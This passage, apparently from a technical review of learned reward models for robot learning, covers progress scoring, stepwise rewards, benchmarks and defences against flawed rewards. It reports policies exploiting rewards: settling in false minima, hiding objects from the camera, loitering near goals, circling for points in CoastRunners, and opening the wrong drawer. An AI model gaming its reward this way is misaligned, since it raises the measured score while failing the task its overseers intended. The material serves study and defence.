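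where $m$ is a margin. Suppose the predictions before and after are 0.60 and 0.62, the margin is 0.10, and the model predicts 0.65 while the cup is on the table. The loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and it disappears once that prediction falls to 0.50. For a stall, the loss keeps predictions close to their value when the stall began. A ten-second hesitation therefore no longer counts as progress.

Nie and colleagues tested these relations on four simulated tasks, measuring average success over the course of policy training.

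| Training of the reward model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Elapsed fractions only | 19.6% |
| Fractions and preferences between whole attempts | 19.4% |
| Fractions and event relations | 36.7% |

Switching off the relation loss but keeping the same mix of recordings gave 19.1%, so the gain came from the relations and not from the additional recordings. Time labels were still necessary, because a model that continued training on relations alone gave nearly the same score to every frame. Its scores had an average range of 0.002 within a recording, which is too little to guide a policy. On unseen recordings with setbacks, the combined model's predictions satisfied only 54% of the relations, up from 42% with time labels alone.

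On real robots, Nie and colleagues adapted the reward model to each task using five successful and five flawed attempts. Marking the events took about a minute per task. After 30 minutes of training, policies succeeded 60.0% of the time on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for a sparse reward. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%.

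### Tracking one step at a time

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step of a task separately instead of scoring overall progress. A vision-language model divides the task into steps, such as grasping a peg and moving it above a hole, and writes a reward function for each. Only the current step's reward is active. When a second vision-language model detects from the camera images that the step is complete, the robot gets a one-time bonus and the next step's reward becomes active. The policy also receives the current step's number.

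Within a step, the reward depends on measured changes in the scene, so a robot that hesitates earns no reward for progress. On a selection of simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 67.8% of the time, compared with 42.8% when all the steps' rewards were active at once, without the bonus. Over 75 tasks, *RoboStep* averaged 49.0% success and the best of five visual progress models averaged 11.8%. The comparison favors *RoboStep*, because its rewards within each step use object positions from the simulator, while the progress models had only images.

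Declaring a step complete too early harms the method more than failing to recognize a completed step. When Zhang and colleagues made the check wrongly accept 30% of incomplete steps, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. Wrongly rejecting 30% of completed steps reduced it only to 66.0%, since the check can accept the step on a later try. Lin and colleagues had found the same imbalance in their reaching task.

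Tracking steps also lets a policy return to an earlier step. Zhang and colleagues undid part of a trained policy's work while it was running, for instance by disturbing an object it had already moved. The policy recovered 1.5% of the time when the step number stayed the same, and 76.0% of the time when the vision-language model could set the number back, without any training in recovery.

The policies for real robots learned in simulated copies of the scenes, where the rewards could use object positions. On four real tasks, they succeeded 25.0% of the time when the vision-language model supplied the current step and 16.7% of the time without it.

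## How policies exploit a flawed distance

A policy exploits a reward when it raises the measured reward without doing the intended task. This can happen even when the distance is accurate on nearly every image recorded before training, because training steers the policy toward any scene that scores well, including scenes that score better than they should. Policies have settled in scenes where the measured distance to the goal is too small, blocked the camera's view, stayed near the goal without finishing the task, and reached unfamiliar scenes where the network's estimates are wrong.

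### Settling for the wrong scene

A false minimum is a scene, other than the goal, whose measured distance to the goal is lower than that of any nearby scene. The most common one has the arm in its goal position and the object untouched, since the arm accounts for most of the pixel error.

In the 64 by 64 pixel example, that scene has an error of 32. Suppose the robot needs 30 steps to push the puck into place and bring its arm back, with an error of 832 until then and zero afterwards. If the error is the penalty at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total discounted penalty is about 21,700 for pushing the puck and 3,200 for leaving it alone forever. Ignoring the puck is therefore the best policy under this reward, so longer training won't fix it.

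Modern reward models can have the same flaw. Robometer, a vision-language model, scores a robot's progress from camera images and a written instruction. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) used it to train a real robot arm to stack cups. Some cups were already stacked, and Robometer scored progress at about 0.5 before any cup had moved. Training lowered the success rate from 45% to 5%, even though the reward also included a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded.

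### Hiding the object from the camera

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The reward was based on people's comparisons of video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

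Pixel distance has the same weakness with a single camera, as the false minimum behind the arm in Tian and colleagues' heatmap showed. Using more cameras makes it harder to hide something behind the arm. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives its reward model images from several cameras because a single view can miss details that the arm covers.

### Loitering near the goal

Some rewards are positive at every step, such as the similarity between the current image and the goal image. Suppose the puck is almost in place, with a similarity of 0.9, and one more push would bring it to 1 and end the episode. The robot has 100 steps left. Without discounting, its two options earn the following:

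| Reward at each step | Wait for 100 steps | Finish now |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 90 | 1 |
| Similarity minus 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Increase in similarity | 0 | 0.1 |

With the first reward, the robot does best by never finishing, unless success brings a bonus of more than 89. Letting the episode continue after success also removes the problem, because finishing then earns 100. Subtracting 1 from the reward penalizes waiting, and rewarding the increase in similarity, which equals the decrease in distance, gives nothing for waiting.

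Rewarding decreases in distance can still fail if the robot has to make the scene look less like the goal before it can finish. Suppose it must move its arm around the puck, which lowers the similarity from 0.9 to 0.5, before the final push raises it to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loses 0.4 immediately and gains 0.5 later. If the push comes 10 steps later, the total is about +0.05, so finishing is worthwhile. If it comes 30 steps later, the total is about −0.03, so waiting is better. Adding a reward of 1 for success would add 0.74 to the 30-step total and make finishing worthwhile again.

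The matched arm has the same problem on a larger scale. Moving it away raises the error by 800 at once, and the later decrease of 832 is worth only 615 after discounting. Tan and colleagues call it a "semantic trap" when a robot prefers well-rewarded intermediate states to finishing the task. They add progress to the reward in a form designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The decrease reward also has to penalize setbacks. If an engineer rewards increases in similarity but gives zero reward for decreases, the robot can move the puck back and forth between similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 and earn 0.4 each time similarity rises. An agent exploited a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues describe how the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored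 about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

The closest case in visual goal reaching is that of the *FOUNDER* agents that looked as if they were running but stayed still.

### Reaching images the network misjudges

*PROGRESSOR* (2024) points out that a robot acts almost at random early in training, so its camera images differ from the expert videos on which a reward model typically learns. Training favours the behaviour with the highest scores, and some scores are high only because of the model's errors on these images. The errors therefore matter more than they would if the robot encountered them at random.

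Suppose a robot can reach 1,000 different scenes whose correct progress score is 0.3, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score among them will then average about 0.62. Errors are usually larger on unfamiliar images, which makes the highest score even more misleading. Planning with R3M's distance had the same problem when the search became more thorough.

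A model can also score an attempt too highly because the motion resembles the task. In one recorded attempt at pouring, a human judge gave the robot 0.4 for partial progress, while Robometer's score rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved. When Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained a policy for this task with Robometer's scores, it succeeded 35% of the time. When they first adapted Robometer using simulated failures, the success rate was 60%.

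### More successes and more wrong drawers

A flawed reward can also reinforce mistakes a robot already makes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared their model, Robometer, with RoboReward, a similar model by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026). Each model supplied the reward for training the same policy on a real robot arm, as well as the signal that an attempt had succeeded. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while RoboReward reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

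In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer can reinforce the same kind of mistake while the success rate rises. In their simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The experiment started with a policy trained on demonstrations. This policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. It then practised for 5,040 attempts, with Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. A control run repeated the training with the drawer's true opening as the reward. Each policy was tested on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

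| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, original training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer's probability of success as the reward increased both outcomes. Three more runs with each of the first and last rewards gave similar results. Everything else was equal, so the difference must come from the reward. The result was similar for any threshold from 5 to 40 mm in the definition of a wrong-object failure. Robometer also hadn't moved the policy much further from its starting point than the true reward had.

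Robometer's original method combines the predicted progress with a penalty of 1 per step, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. This prevents loitering, but a policy can still be rewarded for opening the wrong drawer. In a related set of attempts, the success test accepted 89% of those that opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of the real successes.

Luo and colleagues also trained from a second starting policy, on a different cabinet layout. Training with Robometer again raised the rates of both success and wrong-object failure, by 8.4 and 3.8 points. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into either the right action or the same action on the wrong drawer.

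The problem carried over to a real Franka arm. The policies had practised only in simulation, and each condition had 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before practice to 24.2% after practice with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after practice with the true reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size.

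Robometer seems not to have identified which drawer the written instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the scores for all attempts fell to almost zero. When they asked for the top drawer instead, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher on average. A goal image would show which drawer should be open, making this error less likely. But training can amplify a mistake in the same way whenever a distance overrates an outcome.

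### Which mistakes become more common

Many training methods limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. A standard way to describe this is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $r$ is the score of a whole attempt, and the second term penalises differences from the initial policy. The temperature $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy could give any probability to each possible attempt $\tau$, the best choice would be

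$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Each kind of attempt becomes more or less common according to its score. Suppose the initial policy succeeds in 15% of attempts, handles the wrong object in 15% and fails in other ways in 70%. These outcomes score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.3. Each of the first two outcomes becomes $e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.3} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as common relative to the other failures.

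| Outcome | Before | Score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 0.8 | 38% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 0.8 | 38% |
| Other failure | 70% | 0.2 | 24% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both more than double. With a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the initial one, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all attempts. That average is 0.38 here, so wrong-object failures become more common if they average above 0.38, even if they score lower than successes. In the drawer task, Robometer's average scores were 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall.

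Stronger optimisation gives more weight to small differences between the highest scores. If the wrong object scored 0.85 in the example, success would still rise to 36% at a temperature of 0.3, but at 0.02 it would fall to 8% and wrong-object failures would rise to 92%. Luo and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

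The formula is a useful approximation, although it only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, while real training also creates new behaviour. Luo and colleagues used it to reweight the initial policy's attempts to match the increase in Robometer's score. This gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over all eight runs.

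### What an AUROC of .850 hid

Engineers often judge a reward model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Robometer's AUROC for the initial drawer policy was 0.850, which looks good.

Against wrong-object failures alone, however, it was only .539. It was .914 against the other failures, which were much more common. The initial policy's 512 attempts contained 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures. The overall figure is the weighted average

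$$0.17 \times .539 + 0.83 \times .914 \approx .850.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. More attempts with the same mix of failures would make this figure more precise but would not reveal the fault.

Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller average errors on recorded attempts led to better policies on three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good reason to trust accuracy on recorded attempts, but the result concerns success rates, which Robometer also raised in the drawer task. Neither average error nor success rate measures how often the robot opens the wrong drawer.

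### A prediction made before training

In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by position, not colour. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so Luo and colleagues compared the two outcomes' scores with each other instead of with the average of all attempts.

Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. When a nearly red decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, and the rule predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. Training with Robometer raised their share from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. When the cubes swapped places, the rule predicted no increase in decoy stacks, and they fell from 18% to zero while correct stacks rose to 88%. The rule's prediction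 also held in a third arrangement that included a blue decoy.

The same comparison can serve as a check before training. An engineer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt, and compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was correct in all nine studies, seven of which Luo and colleagues predicted in advance. It can't detect a mistake that the initial policy never makes, so it is unlikely to catch problems with scenes that the robot first reaches during training.

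### Training on failures

Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so Liang and colleagues also train Robometer on failed attempts, successful videos played backwards, and videos paired with the instruction for another task, which get a progress score of zero. On two simulated tasks, policies learned faster with a version trained on failed attempts than with versions trained without them. Lee and colleagues make examples of failure from successful videos by cutting them short or pairing them with instructions they do not fulfil, including some they nearly do.

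These negatives did not prevent the wrong-drawer problem in either model. Luo and colleagues suggest adding negative videos of the same action on a different object in the same scene, which a model can reject only by distinguishing the objects.

Failures from the task itself help more directly. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted Robometer separately with each of four kinds of failure: failures that a person produced by guiding the robot's arm, attempts by the robot's initial policy, videos of people failing on purpose, and simulated failures. They used only five or ten recordings per task, then trained the robot with each adapted model. Average success over three real tasks was between 60% and 73.3%, compared with 40% for the original Robometer. Guiding the arm gave the best average, but the kinds that were easier to collect came close.

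On a separate set of recordings, adapting the reward model to ten of the policy's own attempts per task improved it about as much as five guided recordings did, but adapting it to twenty left it worse than not adapting it at all. The model also trained for longer when it had more data, so the extra training may have caused the decline.

Luo and colleagues had better results from a small classifier that learned to recognise success from 384 labelled attempts. Three quarters of them came from their earlier policy training, including policies that had learned to exploit a reward model. Starting from the second drawer policy, they compared three rewards:

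| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer multiplied by the classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Classifier alone | +15.8 | −1.2 |

The classifier did as well without Robometer, so the improvement came from the labels. The simulator supplied these labels, but a person would have to provide them on a real robot.

### Lowering scores the model may have wrong

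Adversarial push-back avoids labels by treating the policy's own images as less advanced than the expert's. In *PROGRESSOR*, the model predicts progress for an image from the robot's attempt, then trains towards that prediction multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a prediction of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) instead pulls predictions for the robot's images towards zero with high uncertainty, while still training the model on expert videos to predict progress normally.

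Push-back also risks lowering the score when the robot does well. If the robot's successful attempts look like the expert's, one kind of training raises their score while the other lowers it. *ProgAgent* outperformed other rewards learned from video on six simulated manipulation tasks, but that comparison tests the whole system, not push-back alone.

*Robo-Dopamine* includes an optional check that lowers the influence of doubtful scores. The model estimates progress once from the starting image and once from the goal image, and the two estimates tend to disagree on unfamiliar scenes. If $\Delta$ is their difference divided by their mean, the new estimate gets the weight

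$$w = e^{-\alpha\Delta^2}.$$

With $\alpha$ set to 5, estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 give a weight of about 0.11, while two equal estimates give a weight of 1. When the weight is near zero, the robot keeps its previous progress score, so an unreliable jump earns almost no reward.

A pessimistic ensemble scores the same image with several reward models and gives the robot the lowest score as its reward. If three models give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the robot receives 0.3. Luo and colleagues mention ensembles as a defence but do not measure their effect.

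Both methods depend on disagreement between the estimates, so they can't detect an error that all the estimates share. In the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored wrong-object failures well above average. Taking the lower of their scores would probably still have rewarded opening the wrong drawer.

Limiting training doesn't solve the problem either. Wrong-object failures increased steadily as Robometer moved the policy further from its starting point, so stopping early would have reduced both these failures and the number of successes.

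### Scoring a scene with the other objects put back

The most effective defence without labels in *CRITICHACK* changes the images that the reward model receives. After each simulated attempt, the method puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, re-renders the images and has Robometer score them. It leaves the robot and the named object unchanged. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction did not name it, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so opening it earns no credit.

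This lowered the average score of the initial policy's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training with the re-rendered scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that Robometer had made worse, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero, and correct stacks rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, 10.8% of trials were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% after training with ordinary Robometer scores.

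Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm and would have earned no reward under this rule.

Re-rendering requires a simulator and a list of the objects that matter. A policy trained this way can still run on a real robot, as the Franka trials showed, but the method is harder to use when a robot learns directly in the real world. Re-rendering also hides any damage to the objects it puts back. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the re-rendered images show the glass standing, and the robot loses no reward.

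## Which checks predict real task progress

Training a policy on a real robot takes hours, so engineers usually check a distance on recordings first. They may plot it over a successful video, where it should fall steadily, or move an object across the table and make a heatmap of the distance at each position, as Tian and colleagues did. If a simulator or markers supply the object's true position, they can also calculate how closely the learned distance follows the true one.

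A heatmap of the distance can reveal a false minimum, but only in the scenes someone chose to plot. A good distance falls when the arm moves around to the far side of a puck, even though the puck hasn't moved, and this lowers its correlation with the puck's position. A training curve is even weaker evidence if it plots the reward that the policy was trained to raise, as RIG's did on the real arm.

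### Comparing progress with the order of frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) replaces the inspection of curves with a number, the value-order correlation (VOC). VOC is the rank correlation between the progress $v_1,\dots,v_T$ that a model predicts for the frames of an expert video and the order of those frames, $1,\dots,T$. It is 1 if predicted progress rises at every frame and −1 if it falls at every frame.

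"Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners" uses value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between predicted progress and the true order of the frames, to evaluate generative value learning. This method prompts a general vision-language model to estimate what percentage of a task is complete in each of 30 shuffled frames. When the frames were in order, the model gave steadily rising percentages to successful and failed attempts alike, and shuffling forced it to use the content of each frame. The model also gets the first frame as a starting point, because many videos look equally plausible when played backwards. On recordings from the RT-1 robot dataset, the average VOC was 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model judged each frame separately.

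A serious weakness of VOC, the rank correlation between a score and frame order, is that it can rate a frame counter above a correct measure of progress. In a five-frame demonstration, a puck is 40, 20, 30, 10 and then 0 cm from its goal, because it slips back once. A score that just counts frames gets a VOC of 1, while a score that correctly measures how much of the 40 cm the puck has covered gets 0.9. The frame counter also gets 1 on a failed attempt in which the robot pushes the puck to 30 cm from the goal and then stops.

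| Frame | Frame counter, either video | Correct progress, demonstration | Correct progress, stalled attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The frame counter has a perfect VOC on the demonstration. The correct score puts frames 2 and 3 in the opposite order, so each is one rank out, and its VOC is

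$$1 - \frac{6\,(1^2+1^2)}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.9.$$

On the stalled attempt, the counter still reaches 1 even though the puck is 30 cm from its goal. A robot rewarded for increases in this score would earn 0.25 per frame for standing still. Without the slip, both scores would have had a VOC of 1 on the demonstration, so the check would not have distinguished them.

VOC also depends on the quality of the recordings. Generative value learning had an average VOC of −0.01 on DROID, a large collection of household tasks, where many low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or hid the object. Ma and colleagues therefore also use VOC to find bad recordings, but a low value alone doesn't show whether it was caused by the model or the video. They add that VOC suits tasks whose frames have one natural order, but not tasks such as wiping or stirring.

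### Benchmarks that include setbacks

To test whether a model responds to mistakes, a benchmark needs recordings of mistakes and a reference progress score that falls when they happen. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides both in ReSTEP, a set of 3,156 robot recordings of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Of the recordings, 263 contain a mistake, and all end in success.

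Within a stage, the reference progress rises evenly until a mistake begins. If the mistake lasts $L$ frames, progress was $v$ when it began and had been rising by $\alpha$ per frame, the reference then falls by

$$\beta = \min(\alpha,\ v/L)$$

per frame. Afterwards it rises fast enough to reach its usual value at the end of the stage. For example, suppose a stage of 100 frames runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and the robot drops a bottle at frame 50 and recovers control at frame 70. The reference falls from 0.60 to 0.52, then climbs by about 0.009 per frame instead of 0.004.

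Wang and colleagues replaced VOC with the rank correlation between predicted and reference progress, because reference progress can fall. They also reported the average error. They compared SARM, the stage-aware reward model, with their own model, REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. REMORA had the smaller error on parcels (0.011 vs. 0.018) and bottles (0.033 vs. 0.035), but SARM had the higher rank correlation on bottles (0.978 vs. 0.959).

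These averages are a poor measure of how well the models handle mistakes on the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contains any, compared with 25 of 120 on the bottle task. This difference affects what the benchmark can detect. REMORA predicts a probability for each level of progress and chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate. Using the median instead was slightly more accurate on parcels but nearly doubled the error on bottles, to 0.060. ReSTEP also includes only attempts that eventually recover from any mistakes, and Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on either model's output.

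A setback has no single correct size. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference that resets the current subtask to zero when, for instance, the robot drops a screw, but keeps the credit for finished subtasks. Suppose the robot has completed six of nine equal subtasks and spent ten seconds getting halfway through the seventh, so its progress is 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw for two seconds, this reference falls at once to 6/9, while the ReSTEP rule would lower it gradually to 6.4/9. A model that is accurate on one benchmark would therefore have an error on the other.

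Annotators working for Cao and colleagues mark subtask boundaries and periods of poor execution, and a fixed rule turns these marks into a progress curve. In a trial with 12 annotators, reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without changes, compared with 76% when annotators assigned progress scores directly. Marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and direct scoring took 2.6.

The broadest comparison is RRM-Bench-1K, from Liang and colleagues' survey of robotic reward models. It has 1,117 videos of trained policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, so the failures are ones that policies really make. The reference progress score falls when a condition the robot had achieved no longer holds, which happens at least once in more than half of the attempts. The benchmark deliberately collects cases in which the robot moves as if it were succeeding but has no effect, puts an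 object in the wrong place, undoes its own work, or acts where a camera can't show the result. The first three would be rare in a random sample.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, some of which appear below. VLAC-Cut is a reward model trained on failures and recoveries. The GPT and Claude models are general-purpose systems that received the whole video. Final ranking measures how well the order of attempts by last score matches their order by how complete they were. Falling F1 combines the share of real falls a model detected with the share of its predicted falls that were real.

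| Evaluator | VOC | Final ranking | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| RynnValue (4B) | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.235 |

A clock that tracks only elapsed time has the best VOC but detects no drops in task progress. RoboReward's VOC is nearly twice RynnValue's, but it detected only 4% of the drops. Even GPT-6.1 Sol missed three quarters of them. In one video, a robot shelving books knocks the shelf over, and only five of the nine models plotted for that video lowered their scores.

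Overall accuracy hides this weakness because progress rises in nine in ten of the scored changes. A program that always answers "rising" would have an F1 of about 0.95 on rises and 0 on falls, averaging 0.47, which is higher than half of the specialised single-camera models scored. Wrong placements were especially hard to detect, since they look like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. When no camera view showed the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress, and none of the tested interfaces included a "can't tell" option.

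### Models that answer different questions

A benchmark with one reference curve can penalize correct predictions when models predict different quantities. Suppose a robot drops a cup that it can easily pick up again. Three models could all be right if one predicts that the share of the task completed falls from 0.6 to 0.4, another that the time remaining rises from 10 seconds to 16, and the third that the probability of eventual success falls only from 0.90 to 0.89.

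Liang and colleagues group 114 methods by what they predict: whether the task is done, how much of it is done, which of two attempts is better, how much time or reward remains from the current state, or several of these together. Their benchmark therefore mostly tests orderings, such as whether a completed attempt scores higher than one that only looks complete. For predictions of remaining time or future reward, it tests only whether they change in the right direction.

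Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of progress models, likewise conclude that a model can be faithful to progress in some ways and not others. A model can rank attempts correctly even if its scores have no absolute meaning, so picking the best recording doesn't show that a score of 0.5 means the task is half done. Liang and colleagues add that the required accuracy depends on the use. Filtering recordings requires only a good ranking of whole attempts, but training a policy on a reward will steer it toward whatever the reward scores too highly.

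RoboReward detected falls poorly, but complete successes were about twice as common among the tenth of attempts it scored highest as in a random selection.

### Separating successes from failures

Many checks use only the end of an attempt. The best known is AUROC, but an overall value can hide poor performance on one kind of failure. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's AUROC on the drawer task fell from 0.850 to 0.539 when they compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

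VOC can also serve as a success test if the model receives shuffled frames. Stalls and repeated movements make the frames of a failed attempt hard to put in order, so a low VOC suggests failure. On simulated tasks where a policy succeeded about half the time, Ma and colleagues classified 71% of attempts correctly with a VOC threshold of 0.5, and 75% after giving the model one example. Asking the same kind of model directly whether the attempt had succeeded gave the correct answer 62% of the time.

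In RoboRewardBench, by Lee and colleagues, each attempt has a grade from 1 to 5 for its final state. People verified the grades of all 2,831 test examples. Many of the failed attempts were constructed from videos of successful ones, but a subset from the RoboArena project contains attempts by real policies.

The choice of test examples can change the conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model with and without manufactured failures. On the RoboArena subset, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.806 grades with the failures and 0.797 without. On the full benchmark, which covers many more robots and scenes, they were 0.845 with the failures and 1.450 without, so a test on RoboArena alone would have missed the benefit.

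### Why a small error can still ruin a policy

Even on a well-chosen test set, a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret, meaning that the trained policy earns much less true reward than the best policy would.

Suppose a model predicts progress perfectly in 990 of 1,000 test scenes, among which the highest true progress is 0.9. In the other ten, the arm hides the puck, and the model predicts 1 although the true progress is 0. The average error is only 0.01, but a policy that maximizes predicted progress will hide the puck and end with a true progress of 0 when it could have reached 0.9.

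The general reason is that the test set and the policy weight scenes differently. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and $\varepsilon$ the average of $|\hat r - r|$ on the test data. If a policy visits no scene more than $C$ times as often as the test data contain it, the error it meets is at most $C\varepsilon$ on average. Let $J$ be the average true reward per step, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises it, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the learned reward. The learned reward can underrate $\pi^*$ by at most $C\varepsilon$ and overrate $\hat\pi$ by at most $C\varepsilon$, so

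$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2C\varepsilon,$$

as long as $C$ holds for both policies. In the example, the hidden puck makes up 1% of the test scenes but all of the trained policy's, so $C$ is at least 100. The bound is then 2 or more, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test data contain no such scenes, there is no finite $C$ at all.

A larger error also doesn't always change which policy is best. Adding 0.3 to every score raises the average error by 0.3 but leaves the best policy unchanged if all attempts have the same length.

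More test data of the same kind would therefore measure $\varepsilon$ more precisely without reducing $C$. Adding scenes that an optimised policy is likely to reach, such as attempts by partly trained policies and failures that the model scores highly, helps more. Reporting the error separately for each kind of failure also helps more. The deliberately collected cases in RRM-Bench-1K serve this purpose. But nobody can list every scene in advance, because the policy's final behaviour depends on the reward being tested.

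### Offline scores and trained policies

The most direct check is to train a policy on the reward and measure its success. But as both surveys point out, the result also depends on the learning algorithm and the rest of the system, so a better policy doesn't prove that the reward tracks progress.

A fair test changes only the reward. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* labelled the same 150 real demonstrations with four reward models, then used the same algorithm to train a policy on each set of labels. Average success across three tasks ranged from 16.7% to 83.3% depending on the reward model, with ten trials per task. This kind of test can miss policies exploiting flaws in the reward, because the policy learns from fixed demonstrations and doesn't explore.

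A few studies measured both an offline score and the resulting policies. Lee and colleagues found the strongest relation, a correlation of 0.83 in simulation. They compared an untrained model with versions saved at different stages of training, so the quality of the rewards varied widely. They also measured the error on the same tasks that the policies then learned. Among the four reward models that Cao and colleagues compared, those with lower error on 50 unfamiliar tasks led to equal or higher policy success on two downstream tasks.

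On a real arm, Lee and colleagues compared RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model trained for robotics. RoboReward had the lower error on their benchmark (0.665 grades, compared with 0.906) and led to better policies:

| Reward during training | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
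| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

The differences are large for 20 trials each, but with only two models, the benchmark had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

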